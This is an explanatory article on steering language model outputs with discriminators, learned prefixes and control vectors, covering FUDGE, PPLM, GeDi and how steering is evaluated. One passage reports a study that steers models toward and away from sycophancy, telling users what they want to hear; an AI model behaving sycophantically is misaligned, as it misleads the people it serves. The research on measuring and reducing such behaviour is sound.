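# Steering language model outputs with discriminators, learned prefixes and control vectors

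## What it means to control a model's output while it is generating

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, usually called an attribute, on top of whatever the prompt asks for. The attribute might be a formal tone, a positive sentiment or a length of fifty words. Some methods act while the model is writing. They change something about each step of generation but leave the weights (the numbers set by training) of the original model, called the base model, fixed. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, list uses such as keeping specialist terms in a translation, keeping sentence completions inoffensive, and writing poems to a set form.

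### How a sentence comes out, token by token

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model takes the text so far and computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. A sampling program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Suppose a model is drafting an email to a client and has got as far as "Do you". Plausible next tokens include "want", "need" and "prefer". To score them, the model first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention brings in information from earlier positions, a small neural network transforms the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the vector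 it received. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update for the vector h at one position as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h and all earlier positions)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

MLP refers to the small network. The vectors at every layer and position are the model's hidden activations. Each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

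After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position (here, the one for "you") by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "want", 1 for "need" and 0 for "prefer". Their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding 2 to the logit for "prefer" would give "prefer" and "want" a probability of about 42 percent each.

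A nudge at one step also affects later steps, because the chosen token becomes part of the context for everything after it. Context can have a very strong effect. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives the example of "Barack", which makes "Obama" far more probable as the next word. Choosing a token also usually involves chance. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) shows that a model asked for the capital of Australia puts most of its probability on Canberra and some on Melbourne and Sydney, so a random draw will sometimes produce the wrong city. A model defines a probability distribution over possible texts, and controlling the model means changing that distribution.

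### The distribution one would like to sample from

Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a whole text gives P(text), the probability that the base model writes it. The goal of control is P(text | attribute), the distribution over texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(text | attribute) = P(text) × P(attribute | text) / Z

The middle factor, P(attribute | text), is the probability that a finished text has the attribute, such as being formal. In practice, a classifier estimates it. Z is the sum of P(text) × P(attribute | text) over all possible texts. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) points out that this sum is the probability that a text drawn from the base model has the attribute.

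The formula also defines exactly what it means for nothing else to change. For a yes-or-no attribute, it removes every text that lacks the attribute and multiplies the probability of the rest by the same factor, 1/Z. If one formal email was twice as likely as another before, it still is. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, describe this requirement as leaving P(X), their symbol for the base distribution, "otherwise intact". They give the example of translation, where a formal English sentence is useless if it has lost the meaning of the Spanish original. However, if the base model's formal emails are longer than its informal ones, even perfect sampling from P(text | formal) will make emails longer. Some side effects, meaning unrequested changes in other properties, therefore come from the target distribution rather than the method.

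If the attribute is yes-or-no and one trusts the classifier, one can sample exactly from this distribution by generating complete texts and discarding those without the attribute. This takes 1/Z drafts on average, which is five if a fifth of the model's texts have the attribute and a million if one in a million does. Xefteri and colleagues note that computing Z exactly, or sampling exactly from the target distribution, is generally intractable. Practical methods therefore approximate the distribution.

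One option is to train a model to have the right distribution, as Keskar and colleagues did with CTRL. Their model, with 1.63 billion parameters, learned from text labelled with control codes such as "Reviews" or "Legal", and a user could then request a kind of text by its code. The team had to choose the codes before training, which took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips and used 140 gigabytes of text. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on examples of the attribute, takes less computation per attribute. But Li and Liang observed that the operator must store a full copy of the model for each one, which means 774 million parameters for GPT-2 or 175 billion for GPT-3. By contrast, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) needed a classifier of roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, alongside a GPT-2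 model of 345 million.

The storage argument is weaker than it was. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) describes LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices and performs about as well as full fine-tuning. Yang and Klein's other objection has held up better. A model fine-tuned on formal documents also learns whatever else those documents have in common, such as their subject matter, which is hard to separate from formality.

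### Three places to intervene

Go back to "Do you". There are three points at which one can push the model toward "prefer" without touching its weights.

The output is the last place to intervene in the order of computation. A discriminator is a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have the desired attribute. In a formal email, it estimates how likely the openings "Do you want" and "Do you prefer" are to be formal, and these estimates reweight the model's probabilities before the next word is drawn. Yang and Klein use the same pair of words to illustrate their discriminator method. A discriminator needs only the base model's output probabilities, which is an advantage when the operator has no access to the model's internals.

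Another method changes the input before the computation starts. A learned prefix is a short set of trained vectors, placed before "Do you", that don't correspond to actual words. The model attends to these vectors as it would to a written instruction, so they influence every later token. In Li and Liang's experiments, the prefix had about 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model.

A control vector changes a model's hidden activations, which lie between its input and output. The vector is a direction that one multiplies by a number, which sets the steering strength, and adds to the activations at some layer. The remaining layers then turn the shifted activations into new next-token probabilities, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations for two contrasting groups of examples, such as formal and informal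 text, and subtract one average from the other.

The mechanisms behind these three kinds of intervention overlap. The method of Dathathri and colleagues uses a discriminator to move hidden activations. Li and Liang's prefixes set trained values at every layer, so they are also a kind of activation, but at positions that the text does not occupy. Zhu and Zhu prove part of the overlap for a single attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) with the surrounding context held fixed. Under a mild technical condition, changing the vector of one existing token can produce exactly the same output from that head as adding a token to the prompt. This suggests that the choice between prompt and vector is less fundamental than it looks, although the proof covers one layer at a time and Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the equivalence holds for a whole model.

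### From control codes to instructions, and back to activations

The field took its present shape in about a year and a half, with CTRL's control codes in September 2019, the plug-and-play method in December, learned prefixes in January 2021 and FUDGE that April. Most of this work used GPT-2 or models of similar size, which were hard to control by prompting alone. In Li and Liang's preliminary tests, GPT-2 and BART (a model of the same generation) failed to follow plain written instructions, and only GPT-3 succeeded. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, later made a sentence of English the usual means of control. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, measured the change with human raters. Asked to continue a text positively, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 8.11 out of 10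 for positive sentiment, against 7.49 for the same model under FUDGE and 8.04 for continuations that Ashok wrote himself. FUDGE scored a similar 7.63 on the version of Mistral without instruction tuning, so prompting had overtaken it by becoming much better. Activation methods returned at about the same time. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", added the difference during generation, and got affectionate endings to "I hate you because". They hoped that such vectors would bring out behaviour that no prompt could. Results since then are mixed. In October 2026 Zhu and Zhu still described prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and ahead of them in some settings, when text quality is also taken into account.

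### Four meanings of "fine-grained"

Many of these papers describe their control as "fine-grained", but the term does not mean the same thing in all of them. Dathathri and colleagues use it because a user can gradually increase the strength of their method, starting from a setting of zero that leaves the base model unchanged. This does not make the result precise, since nothing ensures that a setting of 0.3 produces text that is 0.3 formal. It is more useful to classify target attributes by how many different wordings satisfy them. A coarse attribute allows many, and a fine-grained attribute allows few because it fixes an exact form, degree, count or phrase. Four kinds of target could be called fine-grained in this sense.

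Exact wording is the clearest example of a target that a model rarely meets without steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests control over the same aim at three levels of detail. For one aim, the coarse level asks for more redundant text, the middle level asks for an immediate paraphrase, and the finest level requires the literal string "(i.e.,". Many texts are redundant, but very few contain that string. On a scale from 0 to 4, unsteered output from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct averaged 1.16 for the coarse language targets and 0.14 for the finest ones. It averaged 0.00 for the finest sentiment targets, such as including the word "hooray".

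A target can also specify how much of a property the output should have. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) contrasts categories such as toxic and non-toxic with a formality score between 0 and 1, where the request might be for a score within 0.05 of 0.3. Pushing harder helps, or at least does no harm, when the aim is only to make the text formal, but it can overshoot a target of 0.3. A score of 0.6 misses that target, as does a score of 0. *LingGen* (2024) likewise distinguishes coarse properties such as sentiment, which existing methods can control, from linguistic attributes with real-number targets, which remain difficult.

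Exact structure is the third kind, and its best-known result needs careful reading. Ashok and Póczos report that none of Mistral-7B-Instruct's outputs complied when they asked for exactly two verbs, although the model came close to or matched the human score on most stylistic tasks. But they also report 0 percent success for "exactly one noun" and 100 percent for "no pronouns" with every method they tried. A checking program that failed to count any parts of speech would produce the same pattern. Their word-count results look more reliable. A written instruction to use between one and five words succeeded 72 percent of the time, and an instruction to use exactly five succeeded 12 percent of the time. Xefteri and colleagues provide independent evidence by asking for sentences with a given syntax tree and scoring the match from 0 to 100. GPT2-large scored 12.31 and Llama3-8B scored 35.33, and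 the team's own sampling method raised both to about 93. Even GPT-4, asked for a sentence with the same structure as "There is always a chance", returned "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective.

The fourth kind, specific knowledge, fits the definition least well. Writing as Marie Curie requires no particular phrase or count and can be done in many ways, but the text has to agree with facts about one person. The coarse counterpart is a general trait such as extraversion. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared control vectors with written prompts on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results out of 100. The vectors did slightly better than prompts on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far worse on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak take this to mean that a vector struggles to inject knowledge. However, the same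 model did well when a prompt named the person, so the facts must already be in its weights, and the difficulty seems to be in retrieving them.

The four kinds also differ in how to check whether control has worked. A text search can find "(i.e.,", and a reliable counter can count the words. A formality score of 0.3 has meaning only relative to a particular trained scorer. Whether a paragraph sounds like Marie Curie is a matter of opinion, and Bas and Novak had another language model, GPT-4.1, judge it.

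## Stating the target and measuring whether control worked

Anyone who wants to control a model's output should first write down the attribute, a way to score it, and what must not change. For the email to a client, "make it more formal" states the attribute only loosely. A testable version would require the email to score 0.7 on a named formality scale, keep the same question to the client, and stay within 10 percent of its original length.

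*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for such a scale. It takes the percentage of words that are nouns, adjectives, prepositions or articles, subtracts the percentage that are pronouns, verbs, adverbs or interjections, adds 100 and halves the result. The score depends on these parts of speech and not on politeness. Changing "we decided" to "the decision" raises it because an article and a noun replace a pronoun and a verb.

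### Attribute strength, instruction following and fluency

Most recent evaluations of steering score each output on how clearly it has the requested property (attribute strength, often called the concept score), how well it still answers the prompt (instruction following), and how naturally it reads (fluency). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had a language model rate each from 0 to 2 and took the harmonic mean of the ratings. Xu and colleagues, whose most specific targets were literal strings such as "(i.e.,", used the same three scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

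The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose an output gets 4 for the attribute, 2 for instruction following and 1 for fluency:

3 / (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 3 / 1.75 = 1.71

Raising the fluency score from 1 to 2 would lift the harmonic mean to 2.40, while raising the instruction-following score from 2 to 3 would lift it only to 1.89. Either change would raise the plain average from 2.33 to 2.67.

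Failing on one property should lower the total because the user needs all three in the same text. A page that repeats "hooray" is enthusiastic but useless as a reply. A fluent, relevant reply with no enthusiasm would average 2.67 out of 4 even though the steering had no effect. The formula is undefined when any score is zero, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the total to zero in that case, and both of these outputs get zero.

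The final score also depends on whether averaging across replies happens before or after the harmonic mean is taken. For example, two replies might both follow the instruction perfectly, but one has the attribute and is unreadable, while the other is readable and lacks the attribute. Their scores for attribute, instruction and readability are (4, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Averaging each score across the replies first gives 2, 4 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 2.40. Taking the harmonic mean for each reply first gives zero for both. Yang and colleagues score each reply first, which is the right order if someone will read the replies one at a time.

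Steering strength needs to be chosen and tested on separate data, because trying many strengths and reporting the best score overstates how well any method works. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of their instructions and reported scores on the other half. Separating the data seems to matter most for checking the properties that steering must not change. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested control vectors for seven behaviours on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The target behaviour increased by almost the same average amount on the selection data (0.125) and on new data (0.124). But of 24 interventions chosen to lower scores on three benchmarks by no more than one percentage point, only 9 met the same limit on new questions. Raj's test was strict, and some of the failures may reflect small samples rather than real damage.

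The harmonic mean covers only three properties. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, adding tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Some activation methods beat prompting on the combined score for the three original properties, but when the team averaged eleven side effects, none produced more of the attribute than the main prompting baseline without also causing more side effects. That average weights every side effect equally, which will suit few applications. For example, someone writing client emails may not care about a small loss in mathematical ability.

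### Wrong distance and wrong direction

Chang and colleagues treat each text as a point in a space with one axis for each measurable property, scaled from 0 to 1. This covers targets that a text can overshoot, such as a formality of 0.3. A request is an arrow from the original text to a target point, and the steering error is the straight-line distance between that target and the model's output.

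They split this error in two. Miscalibration is a wrong distance along the requested direction, and side effects (which they call "orthogonality") are movement at right angles to it:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

side effects = error at right angles to it / distance actually moved

Suppose the client email starts at 0.3 for formality and 0.4 for length, and the request is to raise formality to 0.7 without changing length. The model returns an email at 0.6 for formality and 0.8 for length. Formality rose by 0.3 of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The email moved a total distance of 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²), with a component of 0.4 at right angles to the request, so side effects are 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The steering error is the square root of 0.1² + 0.4², about 0.41. A formality score alone would show that the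 model got three-quarters of the way to its target but would miss the unrequested change in length.

The second measure is harder to interpret when a request covers several properties. If the user asks for increases of 0.4 in both formality and length, and the model raises formality by 0.4 but leaves length unchanged, the formula gives side effects of 0.71, even though nothing the user wanted to keep has changed. This happens because the requested direction is diagonal, with equal increases in both properties, and the formula counts any departure from that direction as a side effect.

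Chang and colleagues applied the framework to models prompted to rewrite text. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so that a learned classifier's errors would not be mistaken for the model's. They drew 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and gave each 32 goals. Each goal called for changing three of the four properties by between 0.1 and 0.7. They sampled goals evenly because ordinary chat logs contain many requests for "more formal and longer" and few for "more formal but shorter". The prompts said "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and they grouped results into the same bands for scoring.

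The models included GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at moving text the right distance, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Size helped much less with direction, where the best median for side effects was 0.718. Since every goal involved three properties, some of that figure must come from uneven responses to the request. Requests that included reading difficulty but left out formality give better evidence of true side effects. When such a request called for a harder text, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was also higher when a request moved the two properties in opposite directions (0.535) than when it moved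 them in the same direction (0.404).

Generating four rewrites with Llama 3.1 8B and keeping the one with the lowest error brought the median error to 0.404, below that of a single attempt by GPT-4.1, although each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered it by at most 0.031. Training the 8B model with reinforcement learning to reduce steering error helped more. In a simpler test with two properties and one change at a time, it cut the mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, while mean side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The comparison of side effects is a little unfair to the trained model, because the original model had copied 13 percent of the texts unchanged, and a copy has no side effects.

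### Grading with the classifier that did the steering

Both of these remedies used the same formulas to improve the output and to grade it. In one rewrite that Chang and colleagues examined, the trained model had to make a news story less formal and changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". The formality score fell by 17 points on the formula's original scale. Interjections rose from 0.1 to 7.4 percent of the words and adverbs from 4.3 to 14.2 percent, and both count as informal in the formula. The filler also lengthened the sentences, so the slangy version scored almost three school grades higher than the original on the reading-difficulty formula.

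The risk is greater with a learned classifier. Steering toward a high score favours both text that has the attribute and text that the classifier wrongly labels as having it, and grading with the same classifier counts both as successes. A separate grader reduces the problem unless it learned the same mistakes from its training data.

Research on detoxification, the attempt to stop models producing rude or hateful text, ran into these problems. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) graded a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on online comments. The researchers filtered the model's outputs with a different classifier to keep steering and grading separate, but they did use Perspective to filter training data. The combined methods worked very well by the automatic measure, cutting the chance that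 at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would score as toxic from 44 percent to 1 percent.

Human raters confirmed that average toxicity had fallen. After strong detoxification, however, they judged most of the texts that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic to be non-toxic. In one heavily filtered version of the model, 30 percent of the outputs with toxicity scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

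Part of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of toxic texts and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 90 of them and 9 harmless texts. If steering leaves only 5 toxic texts, it flags 4 or 5 of them and about 10 harmless ones. The classifier's error rates are the same as before, but most of the texts it flags are now harmless, so any further drop in the number flagged would come mostly from removing harmless text.

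Some of that harmless text is by or about minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how much steering harmed GPT-2 medium's predictions of such text, using perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The plug-and-play method of Dathathri and colleagues multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, which reweights next-token probabilities using a second model, stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. The unsteered model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and the strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowdworkers also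 rated the steered models' continuations as worse when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the training data for toxicity classifiers, in which annotators had too often labelled this dialect and mentions of minorities as toxic.

Rating a sample of outputs might not have revealed this. Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss of coverage in their filtered models, but their raters saw little change in grammar or comprehensibility because they could rate only what the models wrote. Perplexity on human text can also understate the lost coverage. Welbl and colleagues prove a bound on how much filtering can raise a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. If a filter discarded 99 percent of texts mentioning women and kept everything else, the loss would rise by no more than ln(100) / n per token on a text of n tokens. For 100 tokens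 that is 0.046, or a rise of under 5 percent in perplexity, even though the model would have almost stopped mentioning women.

### Perplexity and repetition

Papers on steering often use perplexity to grade the steered text. They give the text to a second model and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. But repetition is very easy to predict, so repetitive text can get a low perplexity without being fluent. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency as rated by a larger model, across versions of SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a Qwen model steered toward formality got stuck on variations of "singular and singularly",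 but its perplexity was only 1.15 times that of unsteered text, far below the study's cut-off of ten times for ruined text.

Macocco and colleagues had more success with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. Two rounds of the carrot sentence contain 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.3. Across their experiments, the ratio correlated at 0.81 with rated fluency. It tracks fluency because current steering methods tend to fail by producing repetitive text, so it would not detect a method that produced varied nonsense.

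### What model judges get wrong

Those fluency ratings came from a language model, as do most of the scores in recent work. Macocco and colleagues checked their judge, OLMo2-32B, against their own blind ratings of 1,200 outputs. Agreement was 0.78 for the attribute, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the disagreements arose when a model asked to "explain a belief" defined the word "belief", which the judge accepted and the human raters marked down.

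Language models are poor judges of anything a program can count. Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two versions of a text was more verbose, and its answers matched the word counts 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement on variety of vocabulary was 67 percent. The judge was small, and "verbose" does not mean quite the same as "long", but a word counter would have measured length without error. Length can also distort a judge's other ratings. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges preferred the longer summary in about 74 percent of the pairs on which they reached a decision. After a word counter had forced the summaries to nearly equal lengths, the figure was 57 percent. A control vector that lengthens replies could therefore raise a judge's quality ratings without improving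 quality.

Checking whether a text meets an exact target requires a program, and that program should be tested on a few texts with known answers. The suspicious noun and verb counts in Ashok and Póczos show why this testing is needed.

### Multiple-choice tests of written behaviour

Many studies check for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Macocco and colleagues object that choosing an option reveals little about how a model writes. Raj's results support this objection. He selected control vectors that lowered scores on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests by no more than three percentage points, then gave the steered models 64 mathematics problems that required written solutions. Accuracy fell by an average of 10 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

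Multiple-choice tests can also mislead about the attribute itself. Raj measured each behaviour by the probability a model gave to one of two prepared answers, and then had GPT-5.6 Sol rate written replies from 0 to 4. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), steering also had the intended effect on written replies, with an average rating of 1.35 when steering away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering toward it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour for each model and did not check GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings against those of human raters.

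By contrast, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that a simple difference between averages was the best way to build a vector on most datasets, in both multiple-choice tests and written answers. The two results are compatible, because the best available method can still fail on a particular behaviour. But some failures have no multiple-choice equivalent. In 12 of Raj's 288 comparisons, all with Llama 3.1 8B, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. He removed those comparisons before scoring, so the averages for written replies exclude some of the worst ones.

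## Reweighting each token with a discriminator

The simplest way to steer with a discriminator is to multiply the probability of each possible next token by the discriminator's estimate for the text with that token added. The justification is Bayes' rule, applied to one token at a time. Given the text so far, there are two ways to write the probability that a particular token comes next and that the finished text has the attribute:

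P(token) × P(attribute | token) = P(attribute) × P(token | attribute)

Dividing both sides by P(attribute), and writing out the dependence on the text so far, gives:

P(next token | text so far, attribute) = P(attribute | text so far plus token) × P(next token | text so far) / P(attribute | text so far)

The denominator is the same for every token, so most methods leave it out and rescale the results to sum to 1:

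P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far plus token) × P(next token | text so far)

Suppose a model drafting the client email has reached "Do you", and gives "want" a probability of 0.5, "wanna" 0.3 and "prefer" 0.2. The discriminator estimates that the finished email has a 0.4 chance of being formal after "want", 0.05 after "wanna" and 0.8 after "prefer". Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of leading to a formal email gives 0.2, 0.015 and 0.16. Dividing these by their sum, 0.375, gives new probabilities of about 0.53, 0.04 and 0.43. "Wanna" almost disappears, but "want" stays slightly ahead of "prefer" because the base model gave it a much higher probability.

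The sum, 0.375, is the average chance of a formal email across the possible next tokens, which is the missing denominator, P(attribute | text so far). Choosing "prefer" raises that chance from 0.375 to 0.8, so the rule multiplies the token's probability by 0.8 / 0.375, or 2.13. When these ratios are multiplied over a whole text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving P(attribute | finished text) divided by P(attribute | prompt). This is the same correction that defines the target distribution for whole texts, so with a perfect discriminator, token-by-token reweighting would sample exactly from that distribution without discarding any drafts.

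No one has a perfect discriminator, because computing the exact value with an arbitrary neural classifier would mean generating every possible continuation, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate this value, and some also change the reweighting rule. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the denominator because it adjusts only the ten most likely tokens, whose probabilities must stay on the same scale as the rest.

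### Learning to predict the finished text

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), which Yang and Klein published in 2021, follows the rule closely. To train the discriminator, they cut each labelled text after every token and gave each unfinished version the label of the complete text. If an email that begins "Do you prefer" is formal, then "Do", "Do you" and "Do you prefer" all become examples of formal text. Some informal emails also begin with "Do you", so the discriminator is trained on that opening with both labels. It minimises its training error by learning what share of the texts with that opening are formal, which is the probability used in the rule.

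That share matches the base model's behaviour only if the training texts resemble what the model writes. For poetry and topic control, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million samples from the base model, GPT2-Medium. For formality, they used existing English sentences labelled for formality.

Each step of generation then works as follows:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities, and the program keeps the 200 likeliest tokens.
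2. The discriminator, a small recurrent network, scores the text so far with each of the 200 tokens added.
3. The program adds the logarithm of each score to the logarithm of the token's base probability. This is equivalent to multiplying them but avoids rounding errors with very small numbers.
4. It rescales the results to sum to 1 and picks a token.

The cut-off at 200 saves computation but rules out every other token, however well it would suit the attribute. In the topic experiment, success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so a larger set would have added little.

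A discriminator that predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute favors different words from one that scores only the next word. In one of Yang and Klein's poems, the model had to complete a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty clear" rather than "clear", which rhymes but would have ended the line two syllables early. A discriminator that checked only whether the latest word rhymed would not have favored "pretty". Similarly, a text about space mentioned a "mysterious ship" before "Earth", although only "Earth" was on the list of space words.

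Yang and Klein also tried scoring words one at a time, by adding a fixed amount to the logit of every word on the topic list. The output often just repeated the list. Human raters judged 49 percent of these texts to be on topic, compared with 75 percent for FUDGE, and rated their fluency 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE.

### Couplets, topics and translations

The poetry experiment tested exact structure. GPT2-Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A program checked all three requirements. The unsteered model never met them. A version fine-tuned for the task met them 21 percent of the time, and FUDGE did so 44 percent of the time. Only 45 percent of Shakespeare's own lines passed, because the program used a modern pronouncing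 dictionary and rejected loose rhymes. The average grammar score fell from 0.52 without steering to 0.44 with either FUDGE or fine-tuning.

The plug-and-play method of Dathathri and colleagues, usually called PPLM, also scored zero. Its classifiers take the base model's last hidden layer as input, whereas FUDGE's discriminators take the text itself. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and Yang and Klein hypothesise that this information is hard to extract from the hidden layer. If they are right, PPLM failed because its classifiers could not detect metre and rhyme well, and its way of steering with them may not be at fault. FUDGE also benefited from a program that could label as many training examples as the researchers wanted, which is possible for few precise targets.

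To test topic control, the researchers had the model continue 20 neutral openings, such as "The issue focused on", on each of seven topics. They supplied a list of words for each topic, then counted how many different words from a second, non-overlapping list of related words appeared in each text. The average was 0.59 words with FUDGE, 0.48 with PPLM and 0.22 without steering. Human raters saw a larger difference, judging 74 percent of FUDGE's texts and 45 percent of PPLM's to be on topic. Doubling FUDGE's strength setting raised its average to 0.76 words but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

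The translation experiment set the strictest limit on what could change, because the model had to turn transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into more formal English without altering their meaning. Yang and Klein measured meaning by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human translations, and formality with a separate classifier. With a translation model already fine-tuned on such conversations, FUDGE raised average formality from 0.41 to 0.48 and barely changed BLEU (22.03 before, 22.18 after). Passing the finished translation through a separate style-transfer model raised formality to 0.97, but BLEU fell to 9.63. The human translations had also been rewritten to read more fluently, so formal wording alone does not explain such a large drop.

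Even a coarse attribute like formality changed little when the meaning had to stay the same. One likely reason is that reweighting can only choose among wordings that are already likely under the base model. If the discriminator gives two plausible translations scores of 0.45 and 0.50, the rule changes the ratio of their probabilities by 11 percent. Many of FUDGE's changes only corrected punctuation or capital letters. The figure of 0.48 is not the most that a discriminator could achieve, because Yang and Klein could have strengthened the discriminator's effect by multiplying its logits by a constant. They chose not to because this departs from Bayes' rule.

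### Using the discriminator's gradient

PPLM uses its discriminator to change the base model's activations. As a transformer writes, it stores two vectors, called a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer, and attention reads them at every later step. Dathathri and colleagues write H for all the stored vectors and ΔH for a change to them, which starts at zero. They then compute a gradient g, the direction in which a small change would most quickly raise the log-probability of the attribute, and update ΔH:

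g = gradient of log P(attribute | H + ΔH)

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ sets how strongly to correct for that length. After 3 to 10 updates, the model uses the altered vectors to compute new next-token probabilities. The process then repeats for the following token.

Following the gradient alone soon produces text that satisfies the classifier but makes no sense. PPLM has two safeguards against this. One is a penalty for moving the next-token distribution too far from the original. The other mixes the steered and unsteered probabilities:

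P(final) ∝ P(steered)^w × P(base)^(1−w)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of w between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well.

On a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, these updates raised the share of texts that human raters judged to be on topic from 11.1 to 46.9 percent. Yang and Klein's raters later judged a similar share of PPLM's texts, 45 percent, to be on topic. Generating several steered drafts and keeping the one with the best classifier score raised the share to 51.7 percent, compared with only 15.8 percent when the drafts were unsteered.

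For sentiment, however, the updates raised accuracy from 19.3 to 39.6 percent but lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Choosing among unsteered drafts was slightly more accurate (41.5 percent) and didn't reduce fluency. Combining the two techniques raised accuracy to 73.7 percent. Changing the activations seems to help most when the base model rarely produces the attribute unaided, as with these topics.

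PPLM needs access to the model's internals, and the repeated updates make it slow. Yang and Klein's topic experiment took a few hours with PPLM and 15 minutes with FUDGE on the same hardware.

### Language models as discriminators

FUDGE's discriminator has to score each candidate token separately, which is why it considers only 200. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary with two runs of a small language model. They trained the model on labelled text with a control code at the start, as in CTRL, so it can predict the next token for either formal or informal text. One run with each code gives two sets of probabilities, which Bayes' rule turns into a discriminator:

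P(formal | text) = P(formal) × P(text | formal) / [P(formal) × P(text | formal) + P(informal) × P(text | informal)]

When the two codes are equally likely and the text so far fits both equally well, the estimate depends only on the new token. If "prefer" has a probability of 0.04 after the formal code and 0.01 after the informal one, the estimate for "prefer" is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8.

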